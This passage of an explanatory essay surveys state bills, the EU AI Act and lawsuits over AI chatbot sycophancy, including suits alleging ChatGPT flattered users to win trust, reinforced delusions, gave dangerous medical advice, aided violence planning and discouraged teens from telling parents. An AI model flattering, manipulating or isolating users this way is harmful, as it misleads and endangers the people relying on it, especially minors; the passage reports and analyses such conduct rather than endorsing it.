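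Two states have come closer to regulating flattery itself. One is Washington, whose House passed a bill in February 2026 against manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, including "excessive praise", according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). Washington has since enacted a law on AI companions that takes effect in January 2027. It doesn't cover systems used only for customer service or productivity, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026), so an assistant that only reviewed business plans might be exempt.

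The other is New York, where the State Senate's *S. 9051*, introduced in January 2026, would restrict chatbots for minors that put "flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". That threshold is sensible because it leaves harmless praise alone. However, the bill would also restrict chatbots that call themselves "I". By June the legislature had sent the governor a bill on minors' chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports a business group's complaint that this bill would effectively bar minors from increasingly essential tools.

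Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects adults as well as children, but it may not cover flattery that a company never intended.

The lawsuits mostly rely on older consumer-protection laws. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies early in 2026 was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Among other things, the state wants an order to stop presenting ChatGPT as safe and a finding that its marketing and distribution are a public nuisance (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

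On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act, while Arizona challenges both the marketing and the design of the product (*When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, Open Magazine). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

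OpenAI answers that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It says teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though we can learn little from an average about the few who spend all night on it.

No court has upheld any of these allegations, and many of them aren't about flattery. Florida also complains about invented legal cases, missing age checks and answers to a gunman's questions about his weapon. Explaining a pistol to a gunman is a serious failure, but it isn't flattery. A state could win such a case without the court deciding whether sycophancy is unlawful.

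The law of unfair practices could reach ordinary flattery more directly. A practice is generally unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. Florida's complaint follows this test closely. People can't easily avoid flattery they don't recognize, so a state has a good argument on that point. Flattery does have benefits, since people enjoy encouragement and sometimes need it. Injury is the hardest part to prove for a user like Maya's neighbor, who has only become a little too sure of himself. But the Federal Trade Commission has long held that a small harm to many people can count as substantial.

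A state would need evidence about ordinary users to make that argument, and it may soon have some. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. According to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), the subpoena covers records on advertising, sycophancy and how the company keeps people engaged. If OpenAI has ever tested whether flattery keeps customers, those records should include the results.
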